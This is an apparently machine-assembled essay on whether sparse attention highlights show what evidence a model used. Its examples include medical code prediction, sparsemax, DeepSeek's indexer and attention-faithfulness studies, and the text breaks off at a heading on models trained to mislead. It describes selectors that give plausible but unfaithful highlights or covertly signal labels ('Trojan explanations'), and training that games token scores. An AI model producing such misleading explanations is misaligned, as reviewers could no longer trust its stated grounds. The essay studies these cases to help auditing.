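# Whether learned sparse attention can show what evidence a model relied on

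## What attention selects and what a reviewer wants to know

A language model uses attention to combine information from different parts of its input. At each step, the model assigns a numerical weight to every piece of text available to it, and pieces with larger weights contribute more to the result. Under sparse attention, most of these weights are exactly zero, or the model skips most of the text without weighing it in full. The remaining text is often short enough to show to a person, so people may present it as the evidence behind the output. It may match what the model used, what a person expected the model to use, or both, and a reviewer can easily mistake one kind of match for the other.

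Medical coding is one example. When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician writes a discharge summary, a free-text account of the stay. Coders then assign it codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard list of diagnoses and procedures, partly for billing. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) presents CAML, a neural network that predicts these codes and shows, for each one, a snippet of text to which it gave high attention. For code 442.84, "Aneurysm of other visceral artery", the snippet describes the treatment of a damaged, bulging branch of the artery that supplies the liver. For code 428.20, systolic heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, the snippet describes a leaking heart valve.

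The aneurysm highlight looks right. The heart failure highlight looks a little off, though valve disease and heart failure often occur together. So far, a reviewer can conclude from either highlight only that CAML gave the passage a high weight when it scored the code. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) describes the attention in CAML's sister model similarly, as indicating which regions of the text carried more weight in the final classification. The highlight does not explain what the model's more than six million learned parameters did with those regions.

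In the CAML paper, Mullenbach and colleagues also ran a much simpler model on the same note, a logistic regression that counts words and ignores their order. For the aneurysm code, it returned the same fourteen words. Because two very different computations produced the same highlight, a reviewer cannot tell from it which one took place. *Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding* (2022) includes an example of the opposite problem, in which the model predicted a code correctly but the highlighted snippets did not meaningfully explain it.

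### Attention in plain words

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers, and an attention layer computes three further vectors from it. The query works like a search request. The key works like an index entry against which the layer compares the request, and the value is the content that the layer passes on when the two match. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give the standard recipe. The layer multiplies the current token's query with the key of each available token, which yields one score per token. It then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

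weight of token *i* = exp(score of *i*) / sum of exp(score) over all available tokens

The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. A fourth token with a score of −5 would receive about 0.06 percent, which is small but not zero.

CAML uses a simplified version. It learns one vector for each of its nearly nine thousand codes and compares that vector with every position in the note, so each code gets its own set of weights over the same text. Before this comparison, CAML blends each run of ten neighbouring words into one vector, so a high weight at one position applies to all ten words and is less precise than a highlight suggests.

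Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no single attention pattern to show. Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute their weights separately and in parallel. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, count 144 heads in BERT, a small model by present standards. Each layer's outputs also feed the next, so by the later layers the vector at the position of the word "artery" may carry information that earlier heads brought in from another paragraph. Whoever draws the highlight therefore has to pick a head or a layer, or average over many, and different choices can give different highlights of the same computation.

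### Dense, sparse and conditional selection

In dense attention, softmax divides weight among all the tokens the model is allowed to see (usually everything earlier in the text), and each gets some. Sparse attention restricts which tokens can receive weight. Tan and colleagues distinguish access, meaning which tokens are eligible, from readout, meaning how the layer weighs the eligible ones. Many sparse designs change only access and still use softmax to weigh the eligible tokens.

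Some designs fix in advance which tokens the model can read. A model might always keep the first few tokens and the most recent few hundred, whatever the text is about. Such a rule doesn't show which tokens are relevant or what evidence the model used. Other designs learn a selector, a component that scores the tokens and chooses which ones the attention layer may read. Researchers also call it a router, a gate or an indexer. It often works on blocks, which are runs of consecutive tokens that it keeps or drops as a whole. The set it keeps for one input is the route.

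A route is interesting to a reviewer mainly when it depends on a condition, which is the question, label, claim or criterion against which the selector measures relevance. In CAML the condition is the diagnosis code, although CAML's own attention is dense. Changing the code from aneurysm to heart failure moves the weight from text about the liver artery to text about the heart valve. For a contract, "Who signed?" and "When does it expire?" should produce different routes. If they produce the same one, the selector has found generally prominent text, and the route does not separate the evidence for one answer from the evidence for the other.

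In a large language model, the user's question usually affects selection less directly. The query, in the technical sense, belongs to the token the model is processing, and the user's question influences it only through the layers below. Selection can therefore change from token to token and from layer to layer. A 200-token answer from a model with 50 selecting layers may involve 10,000 separate selections, and a highlight taken from one of them leaves out the others. *Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) contrasts per-query selection with a selector that picks one set of blocks for the entire pass and hides the rest. Per-query selection limits what each query reads, the paper points out, but the whole context stays available, and the next query may read a block that this one skipped.

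### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

An output relies on a piece of input if removing or altering that piece changes the output. Reliance is a fact about the model and the text, whether or not anyone has highlighted the piece.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. A highlight is faithful if the marked words are the ones the model used, and plausible if a person would expect or accept them as evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone do a task, such as catching a wrong verdict.

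A highlight can be plausible but unfaithful. A companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), gives an example. A model classifies film reviews as positive or negative using two components: a selector picks some words, and a predictor sees only those words. Given the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", the model returns "negative" and highlights "disappointed". This looks reasonable. But suppose that in the training data "Iran" was more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed" was, and that the selector had learned to imitate human annotators, who would never mark "Iran" as a reason. The selector would then compute "negative" from "Iran" but pass on "disappointed", which the predictor reliably classifies as negative. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would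 change the model's answer to "positive".

The predictor provably received nothing but this highlight, so a common convention counts the highlight as faithful. But a reviewer wants to know about the system as a whole, which received more than the highlight, and that alone seems to make the convention suspect.

In the comma case, the highlight is faithful to the predictor but implausible to a reader. Suppose the selector marks a comma whenever the review is positive and a full stop whenever it is negative, and the predictor has learned this code. The highlight shows exactly what the predictor used, and swapping the punctuation changes the verdict, but a reader can't make sense of it. Jacovi and Goldberg call such cases Trojan explanations, and ordinary training does nothing to rule them out. A highlighted comma is still more useful to a sceptical reviewer than the tidy highlight on "disappointed",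 because it at least gives the reviewer a reason to suspect that something is wrong.

This asymmetry matters wherever somebody acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg take the case of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, and the judge can't detect the problem by reading carefully. People who rate a highlight are measuring its plausibility, because they don't know what the model actually used. The same is true of a physician who rates CAML's snippets. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on large language models has leaned too heavily towards plausibility, partly because most evaluations of the models' explanations of themselves test only plausibility.

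Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare the highlight with it. Researchers instead use proxies, such as deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the model's confidence drops. Sun warns that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs, so they recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A useful verdict would then be that a highlight is faithful enough for a given model, task and purpose.

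### Three questions for an audit

"What did the model use?" is too loose a question for a reviewer to settle. It contains at least these:

- Did the model use this passage?
- Did the model use anything outside the highlight?
- Would the output have changed without the passage?

A model can use a highlighted passage even when its output would have been the same without it. Suppose a discharge summary names an aneurysm in the history, the account of the operation and the final list of diagnoses. CAML may draw on all three mentions, but if any one is deleted, the code stays because the other two are enough to support it. In Allchin's terms, a block is necessary if hiding it alone changes the answer, and a set of blocks is sufficient if the answer stays the same when everything else in the context is hidden. Each mention of the aneurysm might be sufficient on its own without any of them being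 necessary.

Showing only that a model used a token is a weak finding, because dense attention gives every token some positive weight, so in a thin sense the model used them all. An audit checks whether the stated grounds of an output are its real grounds, so the reviewer needs to know whether anything outside the highlight contributed and whether the output would have changed without the highlighted text. Suppose a hospital has to show that a patient's insurance status, mentioned somewhere in the note, did not influence the choice of code. A highlight on the liver artery doesn't show this unless the design, or a test, excludes the rest of the note. To show that the code rests on the operation report, someone has to remove the report and check whether the code changes, then do the same for the other places that contain the same information.

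Different reviewers ask different questions. In the paper on highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a user who disputes a decision because the model wrongly ignored a passage, and a developer who wants to know whether an error came from selecting the wrong passage or from misjudging the right one. Both need the highlight's boundary to separate the text that affected the decision from the text that didn't. The highlight in the film review above doesn't do this, because "Iran" determined the verdict even though the predictor never received it.

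### Why sparsity looked promising, and what it is for now

Kadem and Zheng trace the early appeal of attention to the form of its weights, which explicitly map token to token in a way that seems to resemble how people read. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether this map explains anything. Sparsity seemed to remove at least some of the problem. A dense model spreads weight over every position, and the discharge summaries in CAML's training data average 1,485 tokens, so somebody has to choose a cut-off before any text can be highlighted. A selector that keeps thirty tokens gives the reviewer a list of those thirty.

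An attention weight of zero shows only that a token's value vector added nothing to that particular sum. Another head or an earlier layer may already have copied information from the dropped token into one that was kept. A selector that depends on content also had to process the dropped token in some form to reject it, which is how "Iran" entered the computation.

Most people who build sparse attention today want to reduce computation and data movement, rather than show what evidence a model relied on. The number of comparisons in dense attention grows with the square of the length of the text. For a document of 100,000 tokens, one head in one layer makes about 5 billion comparisons of queries with keys. If each query may read only 2,000 tokens, it makes about 200 million, not counting the selector's own computation. Models that write long answers also have to fetch the stored keys and values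 of all earlier tokens for every new token, and sparse access reduces that traffic too. Tan and colleagues treat sparse attention throughout as a way to work within limits on computation and data movement while keeping the evidence a query needs. One such design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, is used in the GLM-5 series of language models.

Researchers who use sparse attention to make models more efficient often still hope that it will also explain the models' outputs. *Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers* (Arthanari, Chang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two claims, which the literature usually makes together. The efficiency claim is that a model can skip unimportant tokens with little loss of accuracy. The interpretability claim is that the signal used to rank the tokens is also an explanation a person can read. An engineer can check the efficiency claim by timing the model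 and scoring its answers, but those measurements provide little evidence for or against the interpretability claim. If a contract states a deadline in two clauses and the selector keeps only one, speed and accuracy can be the same whichever clause it keeps, even if a lawyer would have cited the other.

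## How selection is learned, and what each method rules out

A reviewer can settle part of the question from a model's design, without running an experiment. If a word has no path to the output in the model's computation, the output can't have depended on that word. How much text a design rules out this way depends on how it produces zero attention weights and on how the rest of the model works.

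### One attention distribution per label

CAML computes a separate set of weights for every diagnosis code. Researchers call this label-wise attention, and Ji, Hölttä and Marttinen (2021), in *Does the Magic of BERT Apply to Medical Code Assignment?*, added it to BERT:

*A* = softmax(*HU*)

*V* = *A*ᵀ*H*

Each row of *H* is the vector that BERT's last layer computed at one token's position. *U* has one learned column per code. Multiplying *H* by *U* gives every token a score for every code, and softmax turns the scores for each code into weights, which form the matrix *A*. *V* then holds the weighted average of the token vectors for each code, from which a classifier computes the code's probability. For a note of 2,500 tokens and the full list of 8,921 codes, *A* contains about 22 million weights.

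Training penalises the model for every code it misses or wrongly assigns. The training data list the codes for each note but not the sentences that justify them, so the model can learn to give weight to any text that helps it get the codes right.

Softmax never returns an exact zero, so label-wise attention rules out no token. The firmest exclusions in this system happen earlier, when Ji and colleagues prepare the text. They cut each note off at 512 tokens in one version of the model and at 2,500 in another, and they strip out numbers and punctuation. A laboratory value of 4.1 therefore can't have influenced the code, but a highlight doesn't show that the digits never reached the model.

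### Sparsemax and sparsegen

Sparsemax replaces softmax with a function that can return exact zeros. It subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and sets anything negative to zero:

weight of token *i* = max(score of *i* − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is set so that the weights sum to one. Suppose the words "aneurysm", "artery" and "patient" have scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1. Subtracting τ = 0.75 gives the first two words weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to one. The score for "patient" is below the threshold, so its weight is zero.

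Sparsegen adds a setting, λ, that controls how many zeros appear. In its simplest form, it divides every score by 1 − λ and then applies sparsemax. A λ close to 1 spreads the scores apart and concentrates the weight on one token, while a strongly negative λ brings the scores closer together.

| Token | Score | Softmax | Sparsemax | Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | Sparsegen, λ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
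| aneurysm | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.54 |
| artery | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.38 |
| patient | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

The scores are the same in every column, so whether "patient" and "artery" each count as evidence depends on a number the designer picked.

Both functions train with the rest of the model by ordinary gradient descent. A sparsemax zero gives quite a strong guarantee within its own weighted sum. The score of "patient" could be anything below 0.75 without changing any of the three weights. Under softmax, changing any score changes all the weights. Tan and colleagues mention a recent long-context design, DashAttention, that uses α-entmax, a close relative of sparsemax, to let the number of selected blocks vary with the text.

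### Top-k selection by a separate index

DeepSeek Sparse Attention fixes the number of tokens instead. As the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component, the indexer, scores every earlier token *s* for the current token *t*:

index score(*t*, *s*) = sum over *j* of *w*(*t*, *j*) × ReLU(*q*(*t*, *j*) · *k*(*s*))

Here *j* runs over the indexer's heads, of which there are typically four, according to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026). The queries *q* and the weights *w* come from the current token, and the key *k* comes from the earlier one. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The indexer has its own query and key projections, as *AttentionIndex* (2026) points out, so its scores are not the model's attention weights. The main attention then reads the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens and weights them with softmax.

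DeepSeek trained the indexer in two stages. In the first, it froze the rest of the model and kept attention dense. For each token, it added up the attention weights from all the heads, rescaled them to sum to one, and trained the indexer to match the resulting distribution by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the second stage, DeepSeek turned selection on and trained the whole system on about 944 billion tokens, so that the model's other weights adapted to sparse attention. The indexer still learned only from matching the attention, while the main model learned from predicting the next token.

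The indexer therefore learns to predict where attention would go, and gets no reward for finding the passage that makes an answer correct. Any doubt about whether attention shows what a model used also applies to the indexer's selections. In the second stage, the comparison with attention covers only tokens the indexer has already selected, so it doesn't directly penalise the indexer for tokens it missed.

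Dropping a token removes its value vector from one layer's attention output for one query. The indexer still processes that token, because it must score the entire preceding text for each query, as *ADIndex* (2026) notes. The budget is also generous at 2,048 tokens, so selection excludes nothing from texts up to that length. In a context of 128,000 tokens, the same budget keeps 1.6 percent, which is still around three printed pages for each token the model writes.

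Engineers have also begun to speed up the indexer by replacing its full scan with an approximate search. *AttentionIndex* measures such methods by recall, the fraction of the exact top 2,048 tokens that they recover. At 95 percent recall, about 100 of those tokens would be missing. A reviewer who recomputes the selection with the full scan may therefore get a different set of tokens from the one the running system used.

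*SpotAttention* (Ahmad and Yun, 2026) adds a similar selector to a pretrained model. It freezes the model's weights and trains only the selector, again by KL divergence from the average attention of the heads. The selector ranks blocks by their highest score. One version keeps a fixed number of blocks. The other always keeps the first and most recent blocks, then adds the highest-ranked of the rest until their estimated share of attention reaches a target such as 90 percent. When the fixed version kept half the context, accuracy stayed within one standard error of the dense model's for all five models tested.

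They also trained selectors for one 4-billion-parameter model with two versions of the KL penalty. One version compared the distributions over all tokens, and the other compared them only over the selected tokens. Among the blocks competing for selection, the top block received on average 72 percent of the estimated attention under the full comparison and 34 percent under the restricted one. Both selectors used the same frozen model. A reviewer who saw only the selector trained with the full comparison could easily conclude that the evidence was concentrated in one passage, when the concentration came from the training penalty.

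Tan and colleagues compared 59 documented model releases up to 22 September 2026 and found that attention designs were becoming more varied. In some of these designs, a dropped token is even weaker evidence that the model didn't use it. In DeepSeek's earlier Native Sparse Attention, the model reads selected blocks in full but also reads compressed summaries of the older text, so an unselected block still contributes through its summary. Many recent models mix attention layers with recurrent layers, which combine all the text so far into a running state. The Qwen3.5 models that Ahmad and Yun tested have only eight full-attention layers, and a token that none of the eight attends to can still affect the output through the running state.

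### Penalised on/off gates

Another approach puts a gate on each connection between two tokens and penalizes the model for each open gate. The gates in *Gated Sparse Attention* instead multiply a layer's output by numbers between zero and one. These numbers average about 0.12 and are never exactly zero, so the gates reduce information without excluding it. The Qwen3-Next models use a version of these gates.

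Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use gates that are either open or closed:

probability that the gate from *i* to *j* is open = σ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ)

output at *i* = sum over *j* of gate(*i*, *j*) × softmax weight(*i*, *j*) × value(*j*)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the error in predicting the next token. The penalty on open gates grows while the error is below the limit and shrinks when the error is above it, so training removes connections until the error reaches the limit.

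A closed gate excludes less than a sparsemax zero does. It blocks a word's content, but the word still affects the other words' weights, because the formula computes softmax over all tokens before applying the gates. In the same three-word example, closing the gate on "patient" makes the weights 0.54, 0.33 and 0, and the formula doesn't rescale the first two. If "patient" is then edited so that its score drops from 0.1 to −2 while its gate stays closed, the weight of "aneurysm" rises from 0.54 to 0.61 and that of "artery" from 0.33 to 0.37.

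### Selecting first and predicting only from the selection

The strictest design is the two-part model from Jacovi and Goldberg's film-review examples, in which the selector returns a mask of ones and zeros over the text *x*:

mask = selector(*x*)

prediction = predictor(*x* with every masked-out token removed)

The selector and predictor usually train together to minimize prediction error plus a penalty for each token kept. Because a mask either keeps a token or drops it, a small change to the selector's weights often doesn't change the mask, which leaves gradient descent with no useful gradient. Developers work around this by sampling masks at random during training, or by using soft gates that gradually approach 0 or 1.

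Here a zero means that the predictor had no vector for the token in any layer, but only if the mask applies to the raw text. If an encoder processes the whole note first and the mask then drops some of its output vectors, the remaining vectors may already contain information from the dropped words.

### When a lower layer has already copied the text

A small example shows how that happens. A note contains the words "no fever", and the model has a final position at which it computes its answer. In the lower layer, the position of "fever" gives a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to "no", and the answer position reads only itself. In the upper layer, the answer position gives 0.75 to "fever", 0.25 to itself and exactly 0 to "no". Ignoring everything in the model except attention, the result is:

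0.75 × (0.6 fever + 0.4 no) + 0.25 answer = 0.45 fever + 0.30 no + 0.25 answer

A highlight drawn from the upper layer marks "fever" and excludes "no", although "no" makes up 30 percent of the result. A reader would take the highlight to mean that the patient had a fever.

Draye and colleagues gave a sparsified version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which it completed with "small". Five late attention heads accounted for most of this prediction, and all of them read from the position of the word "large". But when the researchers traced what had shaped the vectors that these heads matched against, they found that "opposite" had influenced them as well as "large". An explanation that cited only "large" would therefore have left out "opposite", the word that determined the answer.

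The per-layer counts in SpotAttention suggest how much room there is for such copying in larger models. With the target set at 90 percent and a context of about 16,000 tokens, the early-to-middle layers of three dense Qwen3 models kept up to 70 to 85 percent of the text, while the last third of the layers kept about 5 to 15 percent. The few positions highlighted in a late layer can already hold content from most of the document. Ahmad and Yun also apply selection only while the model writes its answer. The model first reads the whole prompt with dense attention, so every stored vector can contain something from any earlier token.

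### A guarantee in one direction

Tracing the paths from a token to the output shows what we can conclude from a zero. Before the first layer, each position holds only its own token. After one layer, it also holds content from the positions it read. After two, it can also hold content those positions had read earlier, and so on. If no chain of readings leads from a token to the output, replacing that token does not change the output, provided that the masks stay the same. In the example above, ruling out any influence from "no" would require a zero for it at the answer position in both layers and at "fever" in the lower layer.

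The chains have to include every other channel in the model, such as recurrent states, block summaries and the shared softmax total in the gated design. They also run through earlier words of the answer. For example, the model may not attend to a contract clause when generating the fiftieth word of an answer, but the clause can still influence that word if the model attended to it when generating the tenth word and then attends to the tenth word when generating the fiftieth.

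With a large budget, such chains multiply quickly. If each position reads 2,048 others, two layers can connect a position to as many as 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million, far more than the 128,000 tokens in the context. The actual number is smaller because the selections overlap. But a reviewer can't infer from the budget alone that a particular token was unreachable, and would need the recorded selections for every layer and position.

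A token blocked on every path was not read, but selection does not prove that a token was used. A top-k rule selects k tokens even when fewer are relevant. The main attention may then give a selected token a weight of 0.0001, later layers may discard its content, or two contributions may cancel out. A path therefore shows only that the token could have influenced the output.

### Influence through the choice of mask

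The guarantee holds only if the masks stay the same, and this condition is its weakest point. A select-then-predict model keeps excluded text from the predictor, but the selector processes the full text, so changing an excluded word can change which other words reach the predictor.

The choice of tokens can carry a lot of information, because there are more than 10⁶² ways to pick thirty tokens from a note of 1,485 and only 8,921 codes to tell apart. In principle, a selector could work out the code by itself and signal it to the predictor through an arbitrary pattern of words. The comma and full stop in Jacovi and Goldberg's film reviews are signals of this kind, though their "Iran" example doesn't need one.

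Rafiuddin (2026), in *MaskLoRA*, reports a milder case from actual training runs. His method scores each token and keeps the highest-scoring ones. When he let the training signal flow back through the scores, training occasionally inflated the scores of spurious tokens, which he describes as gaming. Blocking the signal from passing through the scores made the results more stable and barely reduced accuracy.

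DeepSeek's separate training of the indexer has a similar effect, since that training doesn't reward the indexer for passing hints about the next word. Separate training makes it harder for a private code to develop between the selector and the predictor. It doesn't prevent the "Iran" case, because any competent predictor classifies "disappointed" as negative.

Another remedy is to train an adversary, a second predictor that sees only the rejected text, and penalise the selector whenever the adversary predicts correctly. This addresses both film-review cases, because the adversary can use the rest of the review if the selector keeps only a comma, and can use "Iran" if the selector rejects it. However, it also makes highlights longer. If a discharge summary mentions the aneurysm three times, the selector has to keep all three mentions to deprive the adversary of usable evidence, although one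 would be enough for the code.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model first predicts from the full text and a selector then looks for a highlight from which the same predictor gives the same answer. This removes the pretence that the highlight came first. The highlight is sufficient for the answer, but the method no longer rules out that the model used other text, because the original prediction had access to all of it.

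Another option is to limit the selector's input, for example by having it score each word using only that word and the question, then keep the words that score above a fixed threshold. Changing "Iran" could then affect only whether "Iran" is selected. This would no longer hold if the selector could keep only a limited number of words, because each word's score would then affect whether others are selected. It would also fail if the selector used context, but a selector that can't use the "no" next to "fever" will make poor choices.

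A reviewer with access to the model can detect the problem in a particular case without any of these remedies. The reviewer edits the excluded text and runs the predictor twice, once with the old mask and once with a mask the selector recomputes after the edit. If the answer changes only with the new mask, the excluded text affected the answer through the selection.

### What very sparse connections show

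Draye and colleagues pushed sparsity much further than designs built for speed. They applied their gates to two trained models, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and OLMo with 7 billion. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention connections and OLMo kept 0.44 percent. Prediction error, on the measure used in training, rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.24 to 2.29 for OLMo. OLMo's benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original model.

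Their clearest illustration is a pair of toy models with four layers and one head each, trained from scratch to add two-digit numbers. Both models got the sums right. The ordinary model spread information about the digits across all positions. The other model was penalized for its connections, and a person can follow how it adds. In its first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits to be added. In the next layer, it attends to the carry only when there is one.

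The input evidence is the same in both models, because the sum of 47 and 38 depends on all four digits, whichever connections carry them. Sparsity made the procedure readable, which helps researchers study how models compute, but it did not narrow down which parts of the input mattered.

The same distinction applies to GPT-2. The experiments used texts of 64 tokens, so each head has 2,080 possible connections from a token to itself or an earlier one. Keeping 0.22 percent of those leaves four or five per head, or roughly 660 across the model's 144 heads. Linking every earlier token to the last one takes only 63 connections. A model can therefore drop more than 99 percent of its connections and still use every word of the text.

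The main results concern circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular task. To find a circuit, the researchers altered a prompt slightly so that it called for a different answer. They then ran the original prompt, replacing one component's activity at a time with its activity on the altered prompt. They ranked the components by how far each replacement shifted the answer, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90 percent of the model's original preference between the two answers. On a copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the dense one 61. On other tasks, such as working out who received a gift, the dense models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones and 5 to 97 times as many connections.

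These circuits belong to the sparse models. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in GPT-2 before and after the extra training and found an overlap of 40 to 50 percent. For individual connections, the overlap was 5 to 10 percent, against 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. They regard this as expected because the method is meant to reorganise the computation, not preserve it. So an auditor can't sparsify a copy of a hospital's model and present its connections as the grounds on which the original assigned a code. Draye and colleagues also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of behaviour. Their test of longer texts, which they call preliminary, went up to about 8,000 tokens and measured only whether the model still found a planted item.

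### A bound on what the discarded tokens could do

Since most designs leave the discarded text some path to the output, a limit on its influence would be valuable. Rafiuddin offers one for MaskLoRA. The method starts from a frozen language model and trains a small add-on for a particular task, using a standard technique called LoRA. Each token's score measures how far the add-on shifts the token's vector, relative to the average shift in the same layer and averaged over the layers. The model then runs again with only the highest-scoring tokens. If *p* is the prediction from the full text and *q* the prediction from the kept tokens, the bound is:

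KL(*p*, *q*) ≤ *C* × (sum of the scores of the discarded tokens)

Therefore, for a given number of tokens, keeping the highest-scoring ones minimizes the right-hand side.

The proof has two steps. First, the divergence between two predictions is at most twice the largest change in the raw outputs from which the model computes its probabilities. Second, that change is at most the sum of the effects of erasing the discarded tokens. To relate these effects to the scores, Rafiuddin assumes that erasing a token never changes the raw outputs by more than a constant times the token's score. The result depends mostly on this assumption, which comes close to assuming the conclusion that low-scoring tokens have little effect. Rafiuddin also assumes that the layers respond smoothly and that the add-on is limited in size.

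The bound may not hold in general. The score measures what the add-on changed, which can differ from what the token contributes. If the frozen model already handles the word "not" well, the add-on may not change its vector. "Not" then scores zero, and the bound implies that deleting it is harmless, although deleting it may reverse the verdict.

Rafiuddin tested the link by correlating the scores with the sensitivity of the outputs to each token. The correlation was 0.68 in the middle layers and 0.65 in later ones, and the two rankings agreed on about 60 percent of the top tenth of tokens. These results are respectable for a ranking, but an upper bound has to hold for every token, and a correlation of this size allows many exceptions. The constant *C* has no stated value, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how far a particular prediction might move.

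The measured divergence is more informative. With half the tokens kept, it averaged 0.071 across five standard language tasks, compared with 0.113 when Rafiuddin kept the tokens with the most attention. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.071 on a single input allows the probability of an answer to differ by up to 19 percentage points. Even a divergence of zero would show only that the kept tokens are enough to produce the same prediction, not that the full model ignored the rest.

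Rafiuddin recommends treating the selections as "aided attributions, not causal ground truth". He also warns that the method can fail on questions that require several steps of reasoning, because a clue that looks weak on its own gets a low score and is dropped before the model can combine it with the others.

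## Comparing attention weights with other measures of importance

A model's design can show how the discarded text could have affected the output, but not how much the selected text mattered. In 2019, researchers began to check whether attention weights show this by computing each word's importance in another way and comparing the two. If CAML attends most to "aneurysm", for example, "aneurysm" should also rank near the top by the other measure.

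Most of these comparisons use gradients or leave-one-out. A word's gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in that word's vector. Leave-one-out deletes the word, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes.

### Weak agreement and interchangeable weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with these measures, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They listed the CAML paper among work that had treated attention as an explanation, and admitted that one of them had done the same.

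In their models, an encoder turns the words into vectors, a single attention layer takes a weighted average of them, and a final layer predicts the label or answer. The main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each position also holds information about the surrounding words. They also tested an encoder that processes each word separately, for comparison.

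They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are uncorrelated. At 0.4, they order 70 percent of pairs the same way.

| Task | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, words encoded separately |
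|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes code, discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anemia, discharge summaries | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

*Ranges cover the average τ for each predicted class.*

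With the BiLSTM, agreement was weak everywhere and almost absent for the sports posts. It was statistically significant in every discharge summary, but even a weak correlation is significant in texts of about 2,000 tokens. Gradients and leave-one-out also agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, so noise in those two measures is a less likely explanation for the weak results.

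The last column, the most useful one for a reviewer, shows that attention followed the gradients fairly well when each vector held only its own word. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the encoder, which mixes words together before attention weights them. The "no fever" example above shows the same effect in two attention layers. Encoding words separately reduced accuracy only slightly in classification but made question answering much worse.

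Jain and Wallace then looked for different weights that would give the same prediction. In one film review, the model attended to "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They kept the rest of the model fixed and found weights that moved the attention to "was" and still gave 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They report that such alternatives very often exist, and argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

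This argument is less convincing than the correlations. The model never used the alternative weights, so they describe a computation that didn't happen. The BiLSTM may also have encoded the negative sentiment at many positions, in which case almost any weighting would produce a negative prediction. That would be a good reason to doubt that a highlight on "waste" shows all the evidence, but it wouldn't show that "waste" played no part.

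### Removing weights inside the model

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently tested a less demanding claim, that a weight shows how much the vector at its position mattered. The test ignored how the encoder had mixed the words into that vector. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and ran the final layer again. Their main model classified questions and reviews into five or ten categories, and its last attention layer weighted whole sentences.

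Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often almost equal. In 84 to 90 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted category. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to repetition, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the category. They still found it surprising, because these models typically weigh ten sentences or fewer.

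Serrano and Smith next removed items in order of attention until the model chose a different category, and compared how many removals this took with other orderings. Ordering by attention often took fewer removals than a random order. Ordering by gradient, here the slope of the decision with respect to each attention weight, often took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, it found a smaller set than attention did for more than half of the test texts. So even by this lower standard, the items with the highest weights are often not the smallest group on which the decision depends. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

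### The reply, and models trained to mislead

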